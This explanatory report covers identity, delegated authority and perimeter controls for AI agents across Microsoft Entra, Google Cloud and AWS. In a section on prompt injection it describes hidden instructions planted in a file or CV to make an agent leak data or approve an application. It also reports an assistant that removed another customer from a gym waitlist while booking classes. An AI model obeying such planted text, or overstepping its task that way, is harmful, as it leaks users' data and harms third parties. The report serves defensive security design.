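# Identity, delegated access and perimeter controls for AI agents from cloud and platform providers

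## Why AI agents do not fit existing accounts and keys

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a database query, a file download or an email system. Companies now run agents inside their own computer systems, where almost every table, file and mailbox is already protected by access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine who may use which resource, for what operation and under what conditions. Engineers designed these controls for people who log in and for programs that follow fixed code. An agent runs as a program but chooses its next step based on instructions in everyday language, much as an employee would, so many of the assumptions behind the controls do not hold for it.

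### How access control works

A principal is anything an access system can recognise and grant permissions to, such as a person, a program or an agent. Authentication establishes which principal sent a request, for example by checking a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization then determines whether that principal may do what it requested. An employee who logs in but is denied access to the payroll folder has passed authentication but failed authorization. In most companies, a central system called the identity provider authenticates principals and issues tokens about them that other services accept.

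A service account is an account for a program rather than a person. A nightly backup job might log in with one, and several programs often share the same account. An API key is a cruder credential, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service's API, the interface through which other programs call it. An access token is a short-lived credential that a service checks before it answers a request. The token's scope lists what it permits, such as reading files but not deleting them.

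Security engineers try to give each principal only the permissions its work requires, which they call least privilege. This limits the damage from mistakes and theft. Applying it to an ordinary program is tedious but straightforward, because an administrator can read the code, or watch the program run for a week, and grant the permissions it uses.

### An OAuth login, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is the standard for giving an application limited access to a service without the user's password. Before it existed, an application that needed someone's photos asked for the password to the photo site. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could reach far more of the account than it needed, with no time limit. The user could not revoke one application's access without revoking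 access for all of them, and a break-in at any of them exposed the password and all the data it protected.

OAuth separates four parties. The user owns the data. The client is the application that wants access to it. The authorization server checks who the user is, obtains the user's approval and issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data. In the form that Hardt prefers, a login runs like this:

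1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request. The client never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
4. The client presents the code to the authorization server and authenticates itself at the same time.
5. The authorization server returns an access token, limited in scope and lifetime.
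6. The client presents the token to the resource server, which checks it and hands over the data.

The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can later exchange for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without asking the user to approve again. A program that acts only for itself can obtain an access token using only its own credentials.

### One request, three unsuitable credentials

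Suppose an employee asks a reporting agent to summarize last quarter's sales. The agent has to query a sales table in the company's database, fetch a file from the employee's online drive, which another company runs, and have a second agent email the summary. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, work through a similar task, in which an assistant assembles a report from approved records, has it reviewed and delivers it. They point out that every boundary the task crosses needs its own access decision, because permission to read a document does not include permission to send it.

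The agent might reach the table and the drive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools and data sources. MCP's designers left authentication out of the first version and later adopted OAuth for it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body (South, 2025). The agent might reach the second agent through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard way for agents to find each other and send tasks. A2A outlines how agents authenticate but does not specify how one agent can restrict what the next one does.

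Neither protocol settles which credential the agent should carry. The quickest choice is the employee's own login, and *Back to the Future*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as already common. The agent can then do whatever the employee can do, even though the task calls for only one table, one file and one email. The database also records the employee's name against every query, so nobody can establish afterwards whether the person or the agent ran it. This is called impersonation, because the agent appears to the service only as the employee. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent acts for the employee but remains visible as a separate actor. The difference matters most where a company must be able to prove who did what, and NIST gives financial transactions and health records as examples.

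A shared service account keeps the employee's name out of the log, but it must be able to read every row that any of the agent's users may read. If the agent serves the whole sales department, someone entitled only to the European figures can ask for the Asian ones. The database checks only the service account's permissions, so it will supply them unless the agent refuses. If other programs use the same account, the log does not even identify which program made a request. The account also cannot open files on the drive, because the company that runs the drive has no record of it.

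Somebody pastes an API key for the drive into the agent's configuration. As NIST points out, the key does not prove identity, because any person or program with a copy can use it. It usually gives broad access to the service, and people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. The key also keeps working until someone remembers to cancel it, although the agent needs it only for the few minutes it takes to produce the report.

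*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right. The exact percentages probably depend heavily on which organisations answered.

OAuth would handle the drive better than any of the three. The employee approves read access and the agent receives a token, so the employee doesn't have to share a password. South judges that OAuth works well for agents that use tools inside a single organisation while the user waits. The example goes beyond those conditions twice, at the other company's drive and at the second agent.

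### What changes when a model chooses the actions

Hardt illustrates OAuth with a printing service that fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The service could in principle do anything its token allowed, but its code was written to print, so a loose scope was acceptable. An agent has no code that fixes its actions in advance. The model chooses them during the run, based on a stated goal and what it finds along the way, and different routes to the same goal touch different resources. The reporting agent could summarise the sales table itself or send it to an outside summarising service, which would disclose the figures to another firm. The employee's request covers both routes.

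Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how to establish least privilege in this case and offers no answer of its own. An agent with too few permissions stops partway through a task, while one with enough for every plausible route holds permissions that most tasks never need. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, but an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed in the token's scope. The paper favors limiting which resources an agent can reach over trying to list every action it may take.

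Human judgement used to fill some of this gap. Microsoft says it withholds many powerful administrative rights from agents because those rights assume a human administrator with careful intent. An agent can pursue a legitimate goal in a way no one would have approved. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes. Asking the employee to confirm each step restores some control, but only while the employee reads the requests. NIST compares the likely result to a known attack in which the attacker sends so many login prompts that the victim eventually taps "approve".

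Agents also undermine the assumption that each login belongs to one person. OAuth's designers had individual users in mind, and South finds no popular protocol for an agent shared by a team, say in a chat channel where a trainee can read the agent's replies to a manager. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output, which is sensible but requires the system to know who they are. Permissions are harder to set when an agent combines data from several sources. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of the combined data, and whether a user may see it at all.

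Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies that found 144 for every human one. That count includes ordinary programs, so it is a poor measure of how many agents exist, but it does show how crowded company directories were before agents became common. A company can also run many copies of the same model at once, and some agents exist for a single task. Personnel departments have a procedure for when an employee leaves, but a short-lived agent has no equivalent unless someone builds one, and a credential that still works after the agent is gone could be used by someone else.

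If the second agent in the example sends the email under its own authority, it may be able to write to anyone, regardless of what the employee is allowed to do. If it uses the employee's authority, the employee has given that authority to a program they may never have heard of. OAuth can represent such a chain of delegation with nested tokens, but Ibrahim and Li consider it a poor fit for agents that repeatedly pass tasks to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that when one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can spread to the one relying on it.

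### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Now suppose the file on the employee's drive contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to copy the summary to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an order to approve the application inside a CV.

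In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that security engineers are wrong to treat prompt injection like SQL injection, as they often do. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so programmers cannot separate them in the same way. Filters, training and markings around untrusted text make attacks harder, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. His argument depends on how the models work, and a future design might not have this weakness. For now, anyone deciding what an agent can access has to plan for some attacks succeeding.

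The damage such an attack can do depends on the agent's permissions, and this problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for optional debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

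No check had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user who ran it, and could not specify which to use for a particular file. A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into misusing its authority in this way. The reporting agent could easily become one, since it has the employee's access but follows an instruction from whoever wrote the file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a more serious hypothetical case. A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and an attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every recorded action.

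Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate pass for each file that both identified the file and authorized writing to it. Writing to the billing file would have required a pass that the user could not supply. This works when a programmer knows in advance whom each write serves. A model that cannot reliably separate its user's wishes from a stranger's text is, in David C's phrase, an "inherently confusable deputy", so the limits have to come from ordinary rules outside the model. One such rule, which David C relays, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the reporting agent from emailing anyone once it had opened a file that outsiders can edit, which would also block many legitimate reports.

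### Where the controls go

The example needs controls in several places, and the agencies' recommendations cover each of them, starting with identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers make each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates, so that the database can distinguish the reporting agent from the employee and from the agent that sends the email.

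Even with its own identity, the agent needs delegated authority to access the employee's file. This authority is evidence the drive can check that the agent is acting for this employee and within stated limits. A common way to provide it is to exchange the employee's token for one that names both the employee and the agent.

An agent with a proper identity and genuine authority can still try to send the summary to the wrong address, so rules must also apply to individual actions. The agencies call for a central decision on whether to allow each action. In their example, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, and an attacker who takes over one of its components uses those stale permissions to manage customers' accounts.

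A network boundary helps when an agent is tricked into an action that the rules permit. If the company blocks its data from going to unknown destinations, the hidden line in the file cannot make the agent send data to one, even with a valid token. The agencies recommend isolation and segmentation for the same reason, to contain an agent that fails.

All of this depends on an inventory of agents, because a company cannot withdraw access from an agent it does not know it has. The agencies advise keeping a registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key missing from it.

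## Microsoft's agent identities in the company directory

Microsoft Entra Agent ID makes each agent a distinct principal, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, but gives it no keys of its own. The keys belong to a template that many agents can share. Administrators therefore have fewer keys to manage, but anyone who steals one can act as every agent that depends on it.

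Entra ID is Microsoft's identity provider, and each customer has its own directory in it, called a tenant. An ordinary program has two kinds of entry in Entra ID: an app registration, which defines the program and holds its credentials, and a service principal, which is the program's account in a particular tenant. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that agent identities extend this arrangement. An ordinary app registration has one service principal in each tenant, while a template for agents can have hundreds.

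Microsoft advises companies against using a person's account or an ordinary service principal for an agent. A person's account has login rules that an agent cannot meet, such as confirming the login on a phone, and it lists the agent among staff in the company address book. An ordinary service principal does not need to have anyone responsible for it, and Microsoft's special limits on agents do not apply to it.

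### The four objects

An agent identity blueprint is the template for a kind of agent, such as a sales assistant that several regional teams use. It holds a description, the publisher's name, settings for the tokens its agents receive, and the credentials for all of those agents. According to Microsoft, the only thing a blueprint can do in a tenant is create and delete agent identities. Semperis, a security company that tested the system during its preview, tried to remove this permission from a blueprint and could not.

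A blueprint's credential can be a client secret (a password for a program), a certificate with a private key, or a federated credential. With a federated credential, Entra accepts a token from another identity that the developer has configured it to trust. That identity is usually a managed identity, an account that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, maintains for a program running there. Azure changes the keys itself, so the developer has none to store or lose. Microsoft warns against using client secrets in production.

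The blueprint principal is the blueprint's account in a tenant. A company that builds its own agents has both objects in its tenant. When a customer buys an agent from a vendor, the blueprint stays in the vendor's tenant and the customer gets only a blueprint principal. The customer's administrators grant shared permissions to the principal, and the audit log shows it as the creator of new agents. Deleting the principal removes the blueprint from the customer's tenant.

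An agent identity is the account of one agent, technically a special type of service principal. It has an identifier, a display name, a link to its blueprint and a sponsor, which is the person or group accountable for the agent. Administrators can attach permissions to it, but nobody can attach a credential. In the sales example, the reporting agent and the agent that emails the summary would each have an agent identity. An agent identity works only in the tenant where it was created, so an agent can use it to reach the sales table, if the database accepts Entra tokens, but not the employee's drive at another company.

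Some systems, including Microsoft's mail server, Exchange, accept only user accounts. To use them, an agent identity can have a second account, called the agent's user account. The mailing agent would need one to send the summary from its own mailbox. Each of these accounts belongs permanently to one agent identity, and an agent identity can have at most one. Like a person's account, it can have software licences and belong to most groups, but Microsoft doesn't allow it a password or passkey, so nobody can sign in to it by hand. An administrator must give a blueprint an extra permission before it can create these accounts.

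### How an agent without a key gets a token

Suppose the reporting agent queries the sales table every Monday morning with no employee present. It uses the autonomous flow, which Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* sets out. The agent's host, meaning the program that runs it, does the work:

1. The host obtains a token for its managed identity from Azure and presents it to Entra as the blueprint's credential. A field in the request names the agent identity the host wants to act as.
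2. Entra returns an intermediate token, T1, which is good only for a further exchange with Entra. The database would reject it.
3. The host sends another request, this time in the name of the agent identity. It presents T1 as the credential and names the database as the service it wants to reach.
4. Entra checks that T1 came from the agent's own blueprint and was made out for this agent, and issues an access token for the database.
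5. The database reads the token, finds the reporting agent's identity in it, and checks what that identity may do.

The first credential belongs to the blueprint, but the caller at the database is the agent identity. A blueprint can obtain tokens only for its own agents, and each agent has exactly one blueprint. Microsoft's pages differ on how Entra makes the check in step 4. The page on the autonomous flow says that Entra compares the blueprint with T1's audience, the field that identifies a token's intended recipient. *Agent OAuth flows* says that the audience is Entra's exchange service and a separate field identifies the blueprint, which fits better with the rest of the procedure.

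Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, carries out the whole exchange, so developers never handle the tokens. An administrator still has to give the agent identity access to the database. Assigning a database role to the managed identity does nothing for the agent, because the managed identity only authenticates the blueprint. Unpublished agents in a project share one agent identity. When a developer publishes an agent, Microsoft creates a new identity and blueprint for it. The old permissions do not carry over, so the published agent cannot reach the sales table until someone assigns the role to its new identity.

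### Logging in to systems that accept only people

The mailing agent needs a token that Exchange will accept as a user's. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* adds one more exchange to the procedure:

1. The host presents the blueprint's credential and receives T1, as before.
2. Acting as the agent identity, it presents T1 and asks for another intermediate token, T2, instead of a token for a service.
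3. It sends T1 and T2 to Entra together, along with the name of the agent's user account and the permission it wants at the mail server.
4. Entra checks that T2 belongs to the agent identity and issues the access token.
5. Exchange receives a token marked as a user's, with the agent's user account as the user.

The blueprint's credential is again the only real secret in the chain. Microsoft calls this impersonation, but the agent uses its own account. The token does not name the employee who asked for the report. To send the email from the employee's mailbox, the agent needs the on-behalf-of flow, which produces a token naming the employee as the user and the agent as the actor.

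The result is a delegated token, which an application normally receives when it acts for a signed-in person, but Microsoft notes that this flow involves no human. A service that treats a user's token as evidence that a person is present would be wrong in this case. Microsoft says that Entra's audit logs list actions by an agent's user account as those of a user, and actions by an agent identity as those of a service principal. An investigator has to look up the account's identifier to find out that it belongs to an agent.

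### Direct and inherited permissions

Microsoft suggests giving the blueprint only the minimum permissions that all its agents share, and attaching everything else to individual agent identities. The reporting agent would get read access to the sales table, but the mailing agent would not. Microsoft Graph, the API for mail, files and directory data, has two kinds of permissions. Delegated permissions apply when an agent acts for a user, and never exceed what that user can reach. Application permissions apply when an agent acts alone, and can cover the whole tenant.

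Inheritable permissions let an administrator grant a permission once for every agent made from a blueprint. The developer lists on the blueprint the services, such as Graph, whose permissions its agents may inherit. An administrator then grants the blueprint principal a permission for one of those services. From then on, every agent identity made from that blueprint in the tenant receives the permission in its tokens, including agents created later.

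Developers can also declare in advance which permissions an agent needs, so that administrators can review the list before they approve it. However, an application can later ask for permissions that were not on the list, and according to Microsoft, agents can inherit these too.

The choice is also coarse. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* describes two options for each service, all or none, set separately for delegated and application permissions. Suppose the company builds a third agent from the same blueprint to draw organisation charts, and it needs to read every staff profile. If Graph's application permissions are inheritable and the administrator grants the profile permission to the blueprint principal, the reporting and mailing agents can read every profile too. The reporting agent's entry will not show this, because inherited permissions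 appear only in tokens. Granting the permission directly to the chart agent avoids the problem.

### What Microsoft will not let an agent have

Microsoft prevents even administrators from giving agents certain directory roles, including Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator, or any custom role. It also blocks Graph permissions that would let an agent manage all applications, all role assignments or all user accounts. Trying to grant an agent identity a blocked permission fails with an error, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*.

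These limits protect the directory much better than they protect the company's data. Microsoft describes the roles it allows as lower-privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator, which cover a company's mail, files and chats. Azure has separate roles for databases, storage and other cloud resources. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports no restriction on giving agents these roles, including Owner, which grants full control of a resource. A hurried administrator could make the reporting agent Owner of the sales database when the agent only needs to read one table.

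### One blueprint or forty

Microsoft's default is one blueprint for each trust boundary, meaning a group of agents that a single break-in would probably expose together. Agents inside one boundary share a runtime, stored secrets, a file system and a network. If one team runs the reporting agent and the mailing agent in the same container, they can share a blueprint and still have separate identities and permissions. If another department runs the mailing agent on its own servers, that agent should have its own blueprint. Entra cannot detect the boundaries, so the company has to define them.

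An administrator doesn't need another blueprint to disable a single agent identity or to log its activity separately, because each identity can already be disabled on its own and has its own log entries. Running extra copies of the same agent to handle more work doesn't require another blueprint either.

In this example, a company has 40 reporting agents, one for each sales office. Each agent can read its own office's sales table, and ten also have a mailbox. All 40 inherit permission to read staff profiles. The developer used client secrets against Microsoft's advice, and one of them leaks.

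If all 40 agents share a blueprint, the attacker can send the first request of the autonomous flow with the stolen secret and one agent's identifier, exchange T1 for an access token, and read that office's table. The attacker can then do the same with the other 39 identifiers and use the longer flow to open the ten mailboxes. Because a blueprint can create agents, the attacker can also create more, which inherit access to the staff profiles. If each agent has its own blueprint and secret, the stolen secret works for only one of the original agents.

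| After one secret leaks | One shared blueprint | 40 blueprints with separate secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tables exposed | 40 | 1 |
| Mailboxes exposed | 10 | 1 at most |
| Staff profiles exposed | All | All |
| Agents that stop if the company disables the affected blueprint | 40 | 1 |
| Secrets the company has to protect | 1 | 40 |

Separate blueprints don't protect the staff profiles, because every agent has permission to read them. The company would have to remove that permission from the agents that don't need it.

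The other gains depend on keeping the credentials separate. If a developer sets up all 40 blueprints to trust the same certificate or managed identity, whoever controls it can again act as all 40 agents. For this reason, Microsoft advises against reusing a credential across unrelated blueprints. The agents also have to run separately. If one container runs all the agents and stores their 40 secrets, a break-in exposes all 40, and the company has to replace 40 secrets instead of one. For a company that runs its agents in four isolated environments, ten in each, four blueprints are probably sensible, one per environment, so that a leak would reach ten agents.

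A managed identity would have left no secret to leak, although an attacker who takes over the host can still use it to request tokens. A hidden instruction in a file can make the reporting agent misuse its permissions. But where the platform handles the token exchange, as in Foundry, the instruction can't make the model reveal the blueprint's credential, because the model doesn't have it.

An attacker who can add their own credential to a blueprint may not need to steal one. Microsoft requires the Agent ID Administrator role to add a secret or certificate to a blueprint, but people with the lesser Agent ID Developer role can add a federated credential. Companies need to be careful about who has either role.

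The exposure is wider when the blueprint comes from a vendor, because the vendor holds a credential that works for the agents in every customer's tenant. If five customers each run 40 agents from the same blueprint, a leak at the vendor exposes 200 agents in five companies. Datadog Security Labs points out that ordinary third-party applications carry the same kind of risk, but each has only one service principal per tenant. A customer cannot change the vendor's credential but can delete the blueprint principal, though it then loses the agents.

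One blueprint can hold forty agents, well below the maximum of 250 that Datadog and Semperis both give. Microsoft says this cap applies only to outside platforms that create agents without a signed-in user. Foundry and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code, are exempt.

### From preview to general availability

Microsoft introduced Agent ID in May 2025 and opened a public preview at its Ignite conference that November, according to AdminDroid, a software vendor. Agent ID was generally available by May 2026. That release included the identity objects and token flows, but the admin center forms for creating blueprints and agent identities were still in preview in mid-2026. Datadog found in June 2026 that developers could create user accounts for agents only through a beta version of Microsoft Graph.

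Many companies now get agent identities without choosing to. Copilot Studio creates one for every new agent and no longer lets administrators opt out, as KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported in November 2026. Microsoft's pages give conflicting start dates for this, some May and others July. A preview available since October also lets each Copilot Studio agent have its own account, with a mailbox and a presence in Teams.

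From November 2026, ordinary users can create agent blueprints unless an administrator turns the setting off, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026). Application permissions still need an administrator's approval, but more people will be able to create a blueprint whose credential may later give access to many accounts.

In November Microsoft (2026) announced a preview in which agents from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies automatically receive an Entra identity when a customer connects them to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. Microsoft expected to finish adding the platforms in December. Just-in-time roles for agents, which last only as long as a task needs them, are also in preview, according to Microsoft (2026).

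Agent ID is available to every Entra customer, but Microsoft requires an Agent 365 licence to extend Entra's security features to agents. These features include Conditional Access, the rules for allowing or blocking logins. Without the licence, a company can give all 40 agents an identity but cannot apply those rules to them.

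## Google Cloud and AWS identities tied to the running program

An agent identity in Entra is a directory record that a program uses by presenting the blueprint's credential. Google Cloud and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can also tie an identity to the running program. They run customers' agents on their own machines and know which program they started there, so they can issue a credential directly to it, with no password for anyone to store or copy. Google Cloud's agent identities work this way. AWS released a directory of agents in 2025 and previewed identities tied to the running program in December 2026.

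### How a platform confirms what is running

A program that keeps its passwords in a vault still needs a credential to open the vault, and an attacker who finds that credential can get the passwords too. With attestation, the program doesn't need to store this credential, because the platform running it supplies proof of which program is running and where.

Stored keys are riskier with agents than with ordinary programs. Allam (2026), in *How OIDC workload identity works*, points out that an agent able to run commands can read any file or setting its own code can read. If it prints its settings while debugging, any API key among them enters the model's context, goes to the model provider and ends up in the session's logs. Allam is chief technology officer of Trigger.dev, a platform for agents and background jobs, which now offers tokens that expire within minutes as an alternative to stored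 keys.

To issue such a token safely, the platform must know which job is requesting it. *Some things to consider when building an OIDC issuer* (Allam and Arderne, 2026) explains how Trigger.dev does this. The platform gives each attempt at a job its own run token. When the job needs to reach another service, it sends the run token back to request an identity token. Trigger.dev checks that the attempt is still in progress before it signs anything, so a run token left over from a finished attempt can't be used to get an identity token. However, someone who steals a run token while the job is running can still use it to get one.

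### SPIFFE names and credentials

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs and giving them short-lived cryptographic credentials. Each name, called a SPIFFE ID, has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The trust domain is the organisation or system that issues the credentials, and the path identifies one program within it. For example, a company might name its reporting agent `spiffe://sales-company/reports/reporting-agent`. The name is not secret, so a program needs one of two types of credential to prove that the name belongs to it.

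The first type is an X.509 certificate, the same kind of file that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. It contains the SPIFFE ID and a public key, and the trust domain's authority signs it. The program keeps the matching private key and never sends it. When the program connects to a service, it signs some data from the connection with the private key, and the service checks the signature using the public key in the certificate. Someone who has copied only the certificate cannot produce that signature.

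The other type is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text that contains the SPIFFE ID, the intended recipient and an expiry time. The program sends it with a request. JWTs are useful when a proxy sits between the program and the service, because the service then never sees the program's certificate. But anyone who copies a JWT can present it to the same recipient until it expires.

SPIRL's *AWS Web Identity Token* shows how a platform's attestation can lead to a SPIFFE credential. SPIRL sells software for issuing these credentials, and this method is for programs on AWS. Such programs usually get their permissions from a role in AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), the access control system for AWS. A role is a set of permissions that a program takes on by obtaining temporary credentials. The method works like this:

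1. SPIRL's software, running beside the program, uses the role's temporary credentials to ask AWS for a signed JWT.
2. It sends the JWT to the server that issues credentials for the trust domain.
3. The server checks the signature against the public keys of the company's AWS account.
4. The server reads facts about the program from the JWT, such as its account, organisation, region and the tags on its role.
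5. If those facts match the company's rules, the server issues a SPIFFE credential.

The first step depends on a feature AWS added in November 2025, which lets programs identify themselves to outside services with short-lived JWTs instead of stored keys. How precisely the server can identify an agent depends on the information in the JWT. If the reporting agent and the mailing agent use the same role, the server cannot tell them apart by the role's name and tags, and it needs other information to decide which SPIFFE ID to issue.

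### From deployment to first call on Google Cloud

Google Cloud's Agent Identity gives every agent its own SPIFFE ID. It covers agents on Agent Runtime, which is Google Cloud's hosting service for agents, and on Cloud Run, which hosts programs of any kind. It also covers agents in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces. Suppose the company deploys the reporting agent on Agent Runtime and keeps the sales table in a Google Cloud database. According to Google Cloud, the process runs as follows:

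1. A developer deploys the agent. Google Cloud assigns it a SPIFFE ID and an X.509 certificate.
2. An administrator gives that identity permission to read the sales table.
3. The agent asks for an access token, and Google Cloud issues one that is bound to the agent's certificate.
4. The agent connects to the database service, proves that it holds the certificate's private key, and sends the token with its query.
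5. Google Cloud checks that the token belongs to that certificate and that the agent has permission, and the database answers.

Each certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google Cloud replaces it automatically. The SPIFFE ID has the form `spiffe://TRUST_DOMAIN/resources/SERVICE/RESOURCE_PATH`. Permission rules identify the agent by the same string, with `principal://` in place of `spiffe://`.

| Part of the ID | Google Cloud's example | What it identifies |
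|---|---|---|
| Trust domain | `agents.global.org-123456789012.system.id.goog` | The customer's organisation |
| Service | `aiplatform` | The Google Cloud service that hosts the agent |
| Resource path | `projects/9876543210/locations/us-central1/reasoningEngines/my-test-agent` | The project, the region and the resource in which the agent runs |

The identity comes from the resource that hosts the agent. If a developer deletes the reporting agent and deploys it again with the same name and code, the new copy gets a new resource ID and therefore a new identity. It can't read the sales table until an administrator grants permission again. This is inconvenient, but if the identity came from the name, a different program deployed under the old name would receive the old agent's access. Allam and Arderne advise builders of such systems to use only IDs that are never reused. On Google Cloud, the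 old permissions stay in the company's policies as inactive entries until someone removes them.

The agent uses its SPIFFE ID to authenticate to Google's auth manager, a token vault that supplies a credential for the employee's drive. The agent needs this credential because the company that runs the drive doesn't accept the agent's certificate.

### Why a copied token fails elsewhere

An ordinary access token works for whoever presents it. If an attacker copied the reporting agent's token from a log, they could read the sales table from any computer until the token expired. Google Cloud's bound token also requires the private key for the agent's certificate.

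When an agent calls Google Cloud directly, the check uses mutual TLS (mTLS). TLS is the encryption that protects web traffic. Normally only the server has to present a certificate, but in mutual TLS the caller also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The standard way to bind a token to the caller's certificate is to include the certificate's fingerprint in the token. The service then checks that fingerprint against the certificate used for the connection. An attacker who uses a different certificate fails this check, and one who copies the agent's certificate can't complete the connection without a signature from its private key.

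Mutual TLS covers only a single connection. If the agent's traffic goes through a proxy, the proxy opens its own connection to the service, and the service receives the proxy's certificate or none. Agents that use Agent Gateway, Google Cloud's proxy for agent traffic, have a second check called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The caller attaches a small signed statement to each request, containing the request's address and method, the time, and a fingerprint of the access token. The service checks the signature against the key to which the token is bound. An attacker with a stolen token cannot sign a statement for a new request, and services can reject old or repeated statements. Agents use mutual TLS to reach the gateway and DPoP for calls beyond it.

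Google Cloud enforces both checks by default and says that bound tokens cannot be replayed outside the agent's trusted runtime environment. However, an attacker who runs code inside that environment may be able to use the private key without copying it, and the database could not distinguish the attacker's requests from the agent's. If the attacker did copy the key, it would work until the certificate expired, up to 24 hours later.

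### What a service account allows and an agent identity does not

Google Cloud lists three differences between agent identities and its service accounts. Several programs can share a service account, but each agent has its own identity by default. A person or program with the right permission can obtain tokens for a service account and act as it, which is not possible with an agent identity. Developers can also generate long-lived keys for a service account but not for an agent identity.

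If the company with 40 reporting agents ran them on Agent Runtime, each agent would have its own certificate, so a stolen private key would expose only that agent. The company would also have no secrets of its own to protect. This would separate the agents about as well as 40 blueprints, with less work, but the administrator would still have to decide what each agent may reach.

However, this separation is only between hosted resources, and developers sometimes put several agents in one resource. If a developer builds the mailing agent as a component of the reporting agent and deploys them together, both run under the same identity, so the mailing agent can read the sales table. To separate their permissions, the developer has to deploy them as separate resources.

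Agent identities otherwise fit into Google Cloud's existing access rules. Administrators can limit which resources an agent can reach, regardless of its other permissions, and can name agents in the rules of a service perimeter. One exception is that Google Cloud does not let agents have a set of older roles for storage buckets.

### The AWS agent directory of 2025

AWS describes levels of maturity for managing agent identities. At the first level, agents use shared API keys, some roles serve both agents and people, and the logs do not clearly separate the two. At the second, each agent has its own IAM role, and the logs record agents separately from people. At the third, companies use AgentCore Identity to manage their agents' identities in one place.

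AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. Biometric Update's *Amazon releases identity and access management service for agentic AI* covered the launch of its identity service in August 2025, and S&P Global (2026) says AgentCore became generally available that October. The identity service gives each agent a workload identity ("workload" is the industry's term for a running program). AWS's *interface IWorkloadIdentity* defines this as an agent's stable identity within a directory belonging to the customer's AWS account.

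According to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, AgentCore creates the entry automatically when a developer deploys an agent through AgentCore Runtime, which hosts agents, or AgentCore Gateway, which connects them to tools. A developer who runs an agent elsewhere can create the entry by hand and choose its name. One agent can have several entries, such as one for testing and one for regular use.

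The entry mainly controls access to other credentials. An agent uses its workload identity to get a workload access token, then uses that token to fetch API keys and OAuth tokens from AWS's token vault. IAM roles still control access to AWS resources. The reporting agent would therefore read the sales table under its role and use its workload identity to get a token for the employee's drive. If the mailing agent has a separate workload identity but the same role, it can read the sales table too. A company using AgentCore still needs to give each agent its own narrow role, as in the second level of the AWS scheme.

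A manually created entry is also weaker evidence of which program is running than an attested identity. When an agent runs on a company's own server, AWS did not start the program and cannot tell from the directory what is running there. The entry gives the agent a name that administrators can attach rules to, but the company must make sure that only the right program uses it.

AWS says that an AgentCore runtime can accept either requests signed with IAM credentials or requests with a JWT, but not both at once. If the company wants employees to call the reporting agent with JWTs and its own AWS programs to call it with IAM signatures, it needs two versions of the runtime.

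### The AWS preview of December 2026

AWS announced IAM for agents on December 1, 2026, at its re:Invent conference. The preview gives agents and other programs their own identities within IAM itself, based on SPIFFE. According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese press article that cites AWS's description, the AWS Security Token Service compares a program's actual environment with an identity template and issues a short-lived credential if they match. The service already issues temporary credentials for roles.

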